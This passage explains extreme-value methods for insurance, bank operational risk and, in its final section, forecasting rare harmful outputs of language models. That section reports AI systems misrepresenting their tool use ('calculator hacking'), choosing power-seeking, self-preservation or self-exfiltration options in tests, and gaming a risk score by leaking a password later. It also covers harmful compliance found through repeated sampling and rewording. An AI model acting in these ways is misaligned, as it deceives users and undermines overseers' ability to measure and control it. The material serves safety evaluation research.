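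These companies' hurricane models simulate storms and the losses they cause, rather than fitting a curve to past losses. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) describes three stages: a hazard module simulates storms and the wind at each property, a vulnerability module converts the wind into damage, and a financial module applies deductibles and policy limits. RMS had built a set of more than 500,000 synthetic Atlantic hurricanes, according to *Estimating rates of land falling US hurricanes on a 5-year timescale* (Coughlin, Turner and colleagues, 2010).

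Each synthetic storm i has a yearly rate rᵢ and causes a loss Lᵢ to the insurer's present portfolio. The average number of losses above x per year is

m(x) = sum of rᵢ over all storms with Lᵢ > x

The average yearly loss is the sum of rᵢLᵢ. Multiplying every rate by 1.4 therefore raises the average loss by 40% and shortens the return period of a 100-year loss to 71 years. If the losses have a heavy tail, the new 100-year loss is about 1.4^xi times the old one, or about 27% larger when xi is 0.71.

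This approach avoids much of the adjustment problem because it applies every storm to the buildings that exist now. It can also include a storm that hits a city that has no hurricane on record. A curve fitted to company losses can't distinguish such a storm from any other large loss.

But the rates of the most destructive storms still come from a short record. All seven models that Florida had approved in 2021 used the same official database of Atlantic storm tracks, which begins in the 1850s. An unlucky gap in that record affects every model, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. A tail fitted to losses also depends on a short record, usually an even shorter one.

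The models can also disagree widely even though they use the same data. Heitfield found that in the riskiest quarter of Florida's ZIP codes, the lowest loss estimates were similar to the average estimates for the next quarter. The differences came mainly from the modellers' assumptions, including how much weight to give old storms and how to estimate damage from wind. We can't tell from the available data which assumptions are right, just as we couldn't with the threshold for the Danish fire losses.

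The link between weather and damage may be the weakest part. In *Can losses caused by wind storms be predicted*, Rootzén and Tajvidi found that wind data contained some information about a Swedish insurer's risk but not enough for accurate predictions. They warned insurers not to use weather-based methods uncritically. During Hurricane Katrina, more than 50 dykes broke in New Orleans and many others held. Rootzén points out that the damage depended on which dykes broke, so a model could have the right water level and still get the loss badly wrong.

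### Testing for a changing tail and counting unsettled claims

A tail fitted to adjusted losses is useful only if the adjustment makes old and new losses comparable. Brodin and Rootzén tested this by letting the GPD parameters change over time. They found no sign of a trend in xi (p = 0.90) and only weak evidence of one in the scale (p = 0.10). Their data also contained five record losses among 73 storms, close to the 4.9 expected if the losses are independent draws from one distribution.

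Bengtsson and Nilsson ran a similar test on forest damage. Allowing xi to change linearly raised the log-likelihood from −75.30 to −75.29. Twice the increase is 0.02, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But a test with 37 storms has little power. If we split the storms into two equal groups, each estimate of xi has a standard error of about 0.46, so the two estimates would have to differ by about 1.3 for the difference to be significant. The data are therefore compatible with both a constant tail index and a large change in it.

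*Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes*, by Bladt and Henningsen (2026), instead assumes that xi is constant and estimates how the frequency of extreme claims changes over time. In its model, the probability that a claim from time s exceeds a high level is c(s) times a common tail probability, so c describes the relative frequency of extremes. For trends in the tail index itself, the paper refers to a method that Laurens de Haan and Chen Zhou published in 2021.

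The main advance concerns claims that are still open. Large claims can take years to settle, and until then the insurer knows only that the final cost will be at least the amount paid so far. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If the final cost is X and payments have been cut off at C, the insurer sees only the smaller of the two. When X and C are independent,

P(observed amount > x) = P(X > x) · P(C > x)

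Treating payments to date as final therefore makes the tail look too light. If X has an alpha of 1.4 and C has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.6, the observed amounts have an alpha of 2.0. The Hill estimate of xi is then typically 0.50, although the true value is 0.71. A standard correction divides the Hill estimate by the share of the largest observed claims that are settled. That share is 70% here, so the corrected estimate is 0.71.

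Censoring can also create a false trend, because recent claims have had less time to develop. If extreme claims are equally common every year but a very large payment is half as likely to be observed for the latest year, the uncorrected data contain half as many extremes for that year. An insurer could mistake the delay in payments for a fall in risk.

Bladt and Henningsen correct for this with a survival curve for each period. The method sorts the claims near a given date by size. At each settled claim, it multiplies the estimated survival probability by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of claims at least that large. Suppose the claims are 12, 15, 20, 30 and 80, and those of 15 and 30 are still open. Two of the five amounts exceed 25, which suggests a 40% probability of a claim exceeding 25. The survival curve gives (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/3), or 53%, because the open claim of 15 might still grow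 beyond 25.

The actual method gives more weight to claims closer to the chosen date, then divides the tail probability at that date by the tail probability at a reference date. The ratio estimates whether extremes have become more or less common, but not how often they occur. An application to French property and casualty claims illustrated how differences in settlement can distort an uncorrected estimate. The method still assumes that X and C are independent, which may be false if insurers pay more up front on claims they expect to be large, or if the largest claims take the longest to settle.

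## Bank operational losses: capital set from tails without a mean

Banks lose money through fraud, lawsuits, failed processes, faulty systems and outside events such as fires. Regulators call these operational losses. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank capital, let large banks use their own models to set the capital for these losses, and many banks borrowed methods insurers use for storms and fires. The capital had to cover a yearly loss that a bank would exceed only once in 1,000 years, but banks had only a few years of records.

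### Extrapolating to a one-in-1,000-year loss

Garzon Rozo, Crook and Moreira (2017), in *Modelling Operational Risk using Extreme Value and Skew t copulas*, describe the loss distribution approach as one of the most convenient methods available to banks. A bank estimates how many losses N it has in a year and how large each loss X is, and then works out the distribution of the yearly total:

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

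The capital is the amount that L exceeds with probability 0.1%. As Rachev, Chernobai and Menn explain, the bank calculates this amount separately for eight business lines and seven types of event, and adds the results.

When losses have a heavy tail, an exceptionally bad year is nearly always the result of one enormous loss. If a bank has lambda losses a year on average, then for large x

P(L > x) ≈ lambda P(X > x)

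A bank with 100 losses a year therefore needs to know the size that only one loss in 100,000 exceeds. Five years of records would give it about 500 losses. If losses above €20,000 follow an exact power law, the capital is roughly €20,000 × 100,000^xi. That is €6.3 million at a xi of 0.5, €2 billion at a xi of 1 and €20 billion at a xi of 1.2.

The next table shows how much xi matters when an analyst uses a power law to extrapolate from a figure for a less extreme year.

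| xi | From the 99% to the 99.9% yearly loss | From the 90% to the 99.9% yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| 1.0 | × 10 | × 100 |
| 1.2 | × 16 | × 251 |

The first factor is 10^xi and the second is 100^xi. A decade of records provides some information about the 90% yearly loss, which a bank exceeds once in ten years, but very little about the 99% loss.

Sampling error alone makes the capital estimate unreliable. Suppose the bank fits the tail to its 50 largest losses, about 10 a year, and estimates xi at 1. The standard error of the Hill estimate is 0.14. To set its capital, the bank multiplies the threshold by 10,000^xi, so raising xi by one standard error multiplies the capital by 3.7.

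### Estimates from 89 banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the Basel agreements, collected more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks in 2002. In *The modelling of operational risk*, Moscadelli pooled the banks' losses within each of the eight business lines and compared the peaks-over-threshold method with the distributions actuaries normally use. The method described the largest losses well.

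The fitted tails were also extremely heavy. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports that Moscadelli's estimates of alpha ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, or a xi of about 0.8 to 1.4. In six of the eight lines xi was above 1, so the fitted distribution had no finite mean. Xi was significantly above 1 at the 95% level in two of those six, and the data for the other four are compatible with a finite mean.

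When losses have an infinite mean, the expected shortfall, or average loss beyond a given level, is also infinite. Chen and Wang point out that the mean excess plot, which McNeil used to choose a threshold for the Danish fire losses, then no longer works as a check on the GPD. Quantiles such as the 99.9% loss remain finite, so a bank could still report a capital figure without noticing that the mean was infinite.

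In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan also found very heavy tails in some business lines. They analyzed six large banks separately, which avoids the risk that pooling makes the tails look heavier than those of any single bank. They warned that simple methods can produce implausible amounts of capital. Chen and Wang cite more recent estimates for cyber losses that put alpha between 0.6 and 0.7, or xi between about 1.4 and 1.7.

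### How a record can produce an infinite mean by itself

Mixing summer and winter floods hid a heavy tail on the Ahr, but mixing different kinds of bank losses can create the appearance of one. Suppose that 90% of a bank's recorded losses are routine and start at €20,000, while the other 10% are legal settlements that start at €4 million. Suppose also that both kinds follow a power law with a xi of 0.5, so both have a finite mean.

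With a threshold of €20,000, the Hill estimate for the routine losses alone would be 0.5. Each settlement adds log(200), or 5.3, because settlements start 200 times higher. The estimate for the whole record is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.3 = 1.03, which suggests an infinite mean.

Raising the threshold makes the error worse at first. A threshold of €60,000 excludes eight-ninths of the routine losses but none of the settlements, so the two kinds become equally common and the estimate rises to 2.6. It returns to 0.5 only when the threshold reaches about €4 million, which leaves about 50 losses from a record of 500.

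Reporting thresholds can have the same effect even when all losses come from one distribution. Banks have too few large losses of their own, so they add losses from other banks. An outside database may include only larger losses. Suppose a bank records every loss above €20,000 and the database starts at €1 million. If xi is 0.7 in both sources and outside losses make up 10% of the combined sample, the Hill estimate is 0.7 + 0.1 × log(50), or 1.09. The analyst can avoid this by using only losses above €1 million from both sources, but would then keep fewer than four in 1,000 of the bank's own losses.

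Data on other banks' losses can also mislead a bank about how often losses occur. In a report on the Committee's 2008 data collection, the BIS (Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee) compared how often banks lost €20,000 or more, after adjusting for their size. The typical Japanese bank had far fewer such losses than banks elsewhere, and typical banks in North America, Brazil and India had more. A bank that uses data on foreign losses must therefore estimate separately how common such losses would be in its own business, because severity data don't show frequency.

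Legal settlements can enter the loss data years after the conduct that led to them. If a bank mis-sells a product in 2006 and settles in 2013, a model fitted in 2010 omits the loss, much as an insurer's records understate claims that are still open. The settlement then raises the capital figure for years, even if the bank has stopped selling the product. One episode can also lead to several settlements, which the model would wrongly treat as independent losses.

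How a bank sorts losses into business lines can affect whether a line has a finite mean. In notes from November 2014, published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), Moscadelli reported that the most severe losses often belonged to no single line, and that banks were better at sorting losses by type of event. Suppose a line has 50 losses above its threshold and a xi of 0.90. Assigning it one more loss, 10,000 times the threshold, raises xi to 1.06 and more than quadruples the extrapolated capital.

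### Why pooling can raise the capital

*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) uses examples and simulations to examine what such heavy tails mean for a bank's risk management, including the capital discount it hopes to get for diversification. The discount assumes that separate business lines rarely have their worst years together, so the bank as a whole needs less capital than the total its business lines would need separately.

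This works when good and bad results average out, which requires a finite mean. With 10,000 losses and a xi of 0.5, the total is about 180 times the largest loss on average. When xi is above 1, a few losses dominate the total however many there are. The average ratio of the total to the largest loss then approaches a fixed limit as the number of losses grows. This limit is 1/(1 − alpha), where alpha is 1/xi, so it is 6 at a xi of 1.2 and 3.3 at a xi of about 1.43 (an alpha of 0.7).

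If n independent business lines have the same power-law tail, the chance that their combined loss exceeds a high level is about n times the chance for one line. To bring that chance back down to 0.1%, the level has to rise by a factor of n^xi. At a xi of 0.5, eight lines need 2.8 times the capital of one line, much less than the eightfold amount from adding up their separate figures. At a xi of 1.2, they need 12.1 times as much, or 52% more than the sum.

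For infinite-mean losses, adding up the separate figures can give too low a total when the lines are independent. The method looks cautious because it gives the right answer if all the lines have their worst year at once. Chen and Wang describe a related result in which, for certain kinds of positive dependence, stronger dependence makes very large totals more likely if the mean is finite but less likely if it is infinite.

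These calculations apply far out in the tail. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, pooling increases the risk at every level. If the weights θ₁, …, θₙ add up to one and at least two are positive, then

P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

for every x above the smallest possible loss. The result also covers some negatively dependent losses and several other infinite-mean distributions.

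Two losses with a xi of exactly 1 are enough to show how this works. Measure them in units of the smallest possible loss, so that each exceeds x with probability 1/x. If two banks agree to split both losses equally, integrating over the two losses gives the probability that each bank pays more than x:

1/x + log(2x − 1)/(2x²)

The second term is the penalty for pooling. A bank that keeps its own loss has a 10% chance of paying more than 10 units, compared with 11.5% for a bank in the pool. Each bank in the pool pays half of both losses, and the tail is so heavy that half of a very large loss is often still more than 10 units.

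This result is impossible for losses with a finite mean. If the pooled loss were more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level, it would have a higher mean, but a weighted average of identically distributed losses has the same mean as each of them.

### Does an infinite mean make sense for a bank?

The obvious objection to infinite-mean models is that the world contains a finite amount of money, so a bank's losses have an upper limit and therefore a finite mean. On this view, the models are wrong, and so is any conclusion that depends on them.

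Chen and Wang accept that losses are bounded but defend the models because they often fit the data better. They also argue that imposing a limit can give varying or misleading results. The earlier example, a power law with a xi of 1.2 and 100 losses a year above €20,000, illustrates the problem.

| Upper limit on a single loss | Average loss | Capital at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | €0.7 million | just over €2 billion |
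| €20 billion | €1.1 million | about €20 billion |
| €200 billion | €1.7 million | about €20 billion |

The average is finite in every row, but it depends largely on the limit the analyst chose. If xi were 0.5, the average would be about €40,000 with any of these limits. Once the limit is high enough, raising it further doesn't change the capital, which then depends much more on the fitted xi than on whether the true mean is infinite.

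A limit on each loss doesn't remove the penalty for pooling either. In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) proved that the penalty remains up to the smallest product of a loss's weight and its limit. With eight equally weighted lines and a limit of €40 billion on each loss, pooling makes the average loss more likely to exceed any given level up to €5 billion. The theorem doesn't cover higher levels. Capped losses have a finite mean, so a risk-averse owner who cares about the whole distribution would still prefer to diversify.

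The same paper models a market in which each participant starts with one infinite-mean loss. In equilibrium, participants may swap whole losses but never share them, which contradicts the basic principle of insurance. Transferring losses to outsiders who start with none can still benefit both sides if the outsiders tolerate more risk. Chen and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that a real data set comes from an infinite-mean distribution.

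In *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, Cirillo and Taleb offer a compromise by assuming that losses have a very high but finite limit. They use a smooth transformation to link the bounded losses to an unbounded distribution, which avoids the abrupt cutoff of a simple cap. This gives a finite expected shortfall that a bank can use to set capital. The analyst still has to choose the limit and can't estimate it from the records, because no recorded loss has come near it.

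Recent work has widened the case against pooling in some ways and narrowed it in others. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) states that infinite-mean Pareto distributions are "not just theoretical constructs" and reviews extensions to losses with different distributions. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) finds a penalty for pooling some losses that depend on a common background risk.

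But Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, show that the tail alone does not determine whether pooling hurts. Changing the ordinary losses in a model, while leaving its tail the same, can remove the penalty for some portfolios. They also construct a model in which the penalty does not hold over a short period but does over all sufficiently long ones. A xi above 1 is therefore a strong warning about pooling at very high levels, where the earlier calculation for independent losses still applies, but it doesn't prove that pooling is harmful at every level.

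### Regulators withdraw the models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed removing banks' internal models for operational risk from the capital rules. After reviewing the models and their results, the Committee concluded that the models were too complex and that banks' methods differed too widely to compare. These differences had made capital requirements more variable and eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios.

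Heavy tails would produce much of this variability even if all the banks were careful. Two analysts who fit a tail to the same 50 losses could reasonably choose xi values of 0.9 and 1.1, since the gap is less than one and a half standard errors. With the extrapolation factor of 10,000^xi from the earlier example, the bank using 1.1 would hold 6.3 times as much capital as the bank using 0.9.

Accounts differ on how much support the models still had. The Committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, told the trade news site Risk.net that views on them "largely converge" (*Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*). A later Risk.net article, *Op risk capital fight a limp political thriller*, reports that member states were split roughly evenly. The American trade group The Clearing House (2016) and three other associations supported withdrawing the models, but they wanted the replacement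 to reflect each bank's risks better and asked the Committee for the evidence behind its numbers.

The replacement starts from a bank's income and expenses. The "business indicator", BI, combines interest and dividends, services, and financial trading. Slides from 2025 by ABIEventi, the events company of the Italian Banking Association, set out the European Union's version, in which the capital depends only on BI. In billions of euros, the formula is:

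| Business indicator | Capital |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0.12 × BI |
| 1 to 30 | 0.12 + 0.15 × (BI − 1) |
| Above 30 | 4.47 + 0.18 × (BI − 30) |

A bank with a BI of €10 billion must hold €1.47 billion in capital, whatever the tail of its losses looks like. Supervisors can check this figure against the accounts and compare it between banks. But the formula sets the same requirement for a careful bank and a reckless one if they have the same BI, and it doesn't estimate a one-in-1,000-year loss.

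The Committee first planned to combine BI with each bank's own loss history. Risk.net's *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses* cites an industry survey which found that the 2016 proposal could raise capital for operational risk by 75%. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* explains that the final standard of December 2017 let national regulators decide whether to use past losses. Where regulators use them, the capital also depends on the bank's average yearly losses over ten years. If xi is above 1, a single settlement can dominate that average for a decade.

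## How the probability of rare AI behaviours is estimated

Banks had at least some large losses to extrapolate from, but an AI developer may have no recorded case of the behaviour that matters most. Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and users then send it billions, so a harmful answer too rare to appear in any test can still occur every day.

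### What tests without failures can show

Suppose a model fails on each query with the same small probability r, independently of other queries. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−nr), which drops below 5% when nr exceeds about 3. If n tests produce no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A million tests without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion queries. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion at the same confidence level takes about three billion tests without a failure.

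The bound applies to real use only if the test queries resemble the ones users send. OpenAI's researchers try to ensure this by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, regenerated one response in each with the model due for release, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts differed from the rates they measured after release by a factor of 1.75 on average. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, mainly because the simulation differed from the live system.

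This method works only if the simulation produces failures to count. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about one in ten. To estimate rarer failures, researchers either measure how close each query comes to a failure and extrapolate, or deliberately make failures more common and correct the estimate accordingly.

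### The elicitation probability

A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so it may refuse a query on most attempts and answer it harmfully on a few. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, builds a forecasting method on this fact. It defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour being studied. A query with a p of 1 in 10 and one with a p of 1 in 10 million can both pass a single test.

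If the behaviour is producing one specific text, multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in that text gives p without repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues used this method for most of their experiments.

They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.5.
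- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one output shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

The method converts each elicitation probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score is −2.63 when p is one in a million, 0.37 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Let S(x) be the share of queries that score above x. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores the logarithm of S falls in a straight line:

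log S(x) = ax + b

The slope a is negative. A straight line here means an exponential tail, so the method fixes the xi of the scores at zero, as hydrologists did for Venezuela's rainfall. One reason for this choice is an analogy with training, which makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it. A model's average loss, which is also a −log p, falls as a power of the computation used in training, and searching more queries for the highest p resembles using more computation.

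The analyst fits the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q) is 1/n, and

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints log n − b in the second line, but the sign is wrong and it should be log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form. The last step turns the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

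Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% reach a p of 10^−6, the top 0.1% reach 10^−4, and the ten highest scores lie on a line. Each tenfold increase in n then divides −log p by 1.5. In the right-hand columns, the top 0.1% reach only 3 × 10^−5, so the divisor is 1.33.

| Share of queries | −log p | p | −log p, second case | p, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
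| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 10.4 | 0.00003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | 7.9 | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | 5.9 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 | 4.5 | 0.012 |

The one-in-a-million query therefore has a p of about 0.065 in the first case and 0.012 in the second. The misprinted formula would give 0.997 in the first case.

The other two quantities can be calculated from the same lines. In the first case, a model that answers a million queries has a 74% chance of at least one harmful output, even though its worst query would probably produce a refusal. In the second case, the chance is 25%. The behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries with a p above 0.5, differs much more between the cases. It is one in 2.4 billion in the first and one in 3.9 trillion in the second, a factor of 1,600.

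Estimates from ten scores also vary a lot by chance. Only nine scores lie above the lowest, so even if the tail is perfectly exponential, the estimated rate at which scores grow has a standard error of about a third of its value. Changing that rate by a third in either direction, while keeping the top 0.1% at 10^−4, gives estimates from 0.017 to 0.16 for the one-in-a-million query.

### How accurate the forecasts were

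For the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological subjects and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. They split the queries into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets, forecast the deployment results from the evaluation sets, and compared the forecasts with the actual values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its estimate of the tail.

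The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through ten scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple-choice tests, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice tests, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

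The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method barely improved.

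The direction of the error matters too, because an underestimate gives developers false confidence. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate it.

The multiple-choice tests covered power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its own weights or important information elsewhere. Jones and colleagues used a model to help write 107 questions, each with one misaligned option. A power-seeking option might have the model design a government agency's policies instead of just analysing data for them. They combined the questions with about 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that tell a model, for example, to act as a medical or sales assistant. Here p is the probability that Claude 3.5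 Sonnet picks the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

The worst-query errors of 0.06 and 0.12 are small partly because a p that is already 0.3 can rise by only half an order of magnitude. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the evaluation has made the misaligned option the more likely one. In those cases the errors were 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal method. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect how it behaves when it can respond freely.

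In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues used repeated sampling instead of the probability of a fixed text, so that harmful answers worded differently also counted. They drew at least 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. The forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where the highest p was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above 0.5 in deployment. This method required at least a million outputs, which is why most of their evidence comes from fixed texts.

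They acknowledge several other limits. A forecast from ten scores depends on which queries happen to be in the evaluation, and a small evaluation may not reach the true tail. They give no uncertainty ranges. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on deployments at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluations, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running them all. They expect the method to work at that scale with only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested.

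### Forecasts for real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. They defined p as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was lower than the highest value in the deployment set.

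The errors were large even when the extrapolation was only twentyfold, from evaluation sets of 44 prompts to deployment sets of 891. The typical error for four sizes of the Qwen3 model was 1.1 to 2.6 orders of magnitude. This was partly because the evaluation sets were small. The ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of each set, and many of them were probably not in the tail.

Schwarzer and Niekum traced the error to three sources, including noise and curvature. Noise from the small number of scores pushes the forecast up on average, even when the tail is exactly exponential. In the worked example, their formula gives an average bias of 0.5 in the score, enough to turn a true p of 0.065 into a forecast of 0.19. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and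 too high if it is lighter.

The third is a rare kind of query that the evaluation misses, which always makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, an evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the evaluation describes only ordinary prompts, so fitting it more carefully does not correct the forecast.

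For real prompts, the forecast can be too low or too high. When the smallest Qwen3 model was tested with a similar offensive-word score, the average forecast for a deployment ten times as large as the evaluation set was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin.

As a remedy, the researchers propose fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Earlier training runs on those prompts had improved the forecasts but ruined the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, so the researchers do not count those runs as evidence. A model can also lower its risk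 score without becoming safer, for example by giving away the password later in its reply. The researchers recommend checking for this with measurements not used in training.

### Importance sampling for rare outputs

Jones and colleagues needed p for every query in an evaluation, and repeated sampling took too much computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a way to estimate p with less computation. They first measured how much a single test misses. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to bypass the safeguards. Each model gave one greedy output, which always uses the most likely next token, and then 10,000 random ones. A separate judge model decided which outputs were harmful.

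| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy output | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of queries that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully at least once rose from 5 to about 232. This does not mean that the model usually complies, because a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful output per attempt has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts. Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

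False alarms by the judge could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of queries even if a model never gave any. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. If its false-alarm rate is the same for every model, false alarms can explain at most about 18 percentage points of Llama's 74%.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing them from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful output x then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it. With k samples, the estimate is

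p ≈ (1/k) · [sum of f(x)/g(x) over the harmful outputs]

where f(x) is the probability of x under the original model and g(x) its probability under the altered one.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing no harmful output is 95%. Now suppose the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time and every harmful output is 2,000 times as likely as before. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 outputs are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. Their sum is 0.05, which divided by 500 gives 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take more than a million samples.

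In practice, Angell and colleagues achieved much smaller savings, needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The savings were smaller because the ratio f(x)/g(x) varies greatly between outputs, so a few large values can dominate the sum. The estimate is correct on average, but if the altered model seldom gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives comparatively often, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. To limit this, the researchers blended the altered model with the original, choosing the blend they expected to have the smallest error.

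The method's estimates mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples per query, but the direct estimates are themselves imprecise. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true probability anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%. When the probability is far below 1 in 10,000, direct sampling usually finds no harmful outputs, so there is nothing to compare with. Some of the importance sampling estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and no direct test of this size could confirm them.

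Importance sampling also worked for behaviour that the prompts did not request. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size for flattery and making up facts, each tested with 20 ordinary but leading questions. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

Building the altered model and calculating its probabilities requires access to the original model's weights, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single exchanges, with models that do not reason at length before answering.

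### Small changes in wording

The elicitation probability is specific to the exact wording of a query, and a small change can shift it by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For Llama-3.1-8B, one query's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the most harmful rewording.

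The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers also sampled directly from the original models, drawing 100 outputs for each of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%. A low p for one wording is therefore poor evidence that a model will handle the same request safely when it is phrased differently.

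Angell and colleagues also used the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk for new queries. If F(t) is the share of evaluation queries with a p of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings predicted the results for the other 70% well. This test was easier than the ones Jones and colleagues used, because the researchers split the rewordings at random and nearly every request in the 70% also had rewordings in the 30%. The formula also uses only the observed values of p, so it gives no chance of exceeding the highest of them. A developer who wants to estimate the chance of higher values still has to extrapolate.

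### Methods for still smaller probabilities

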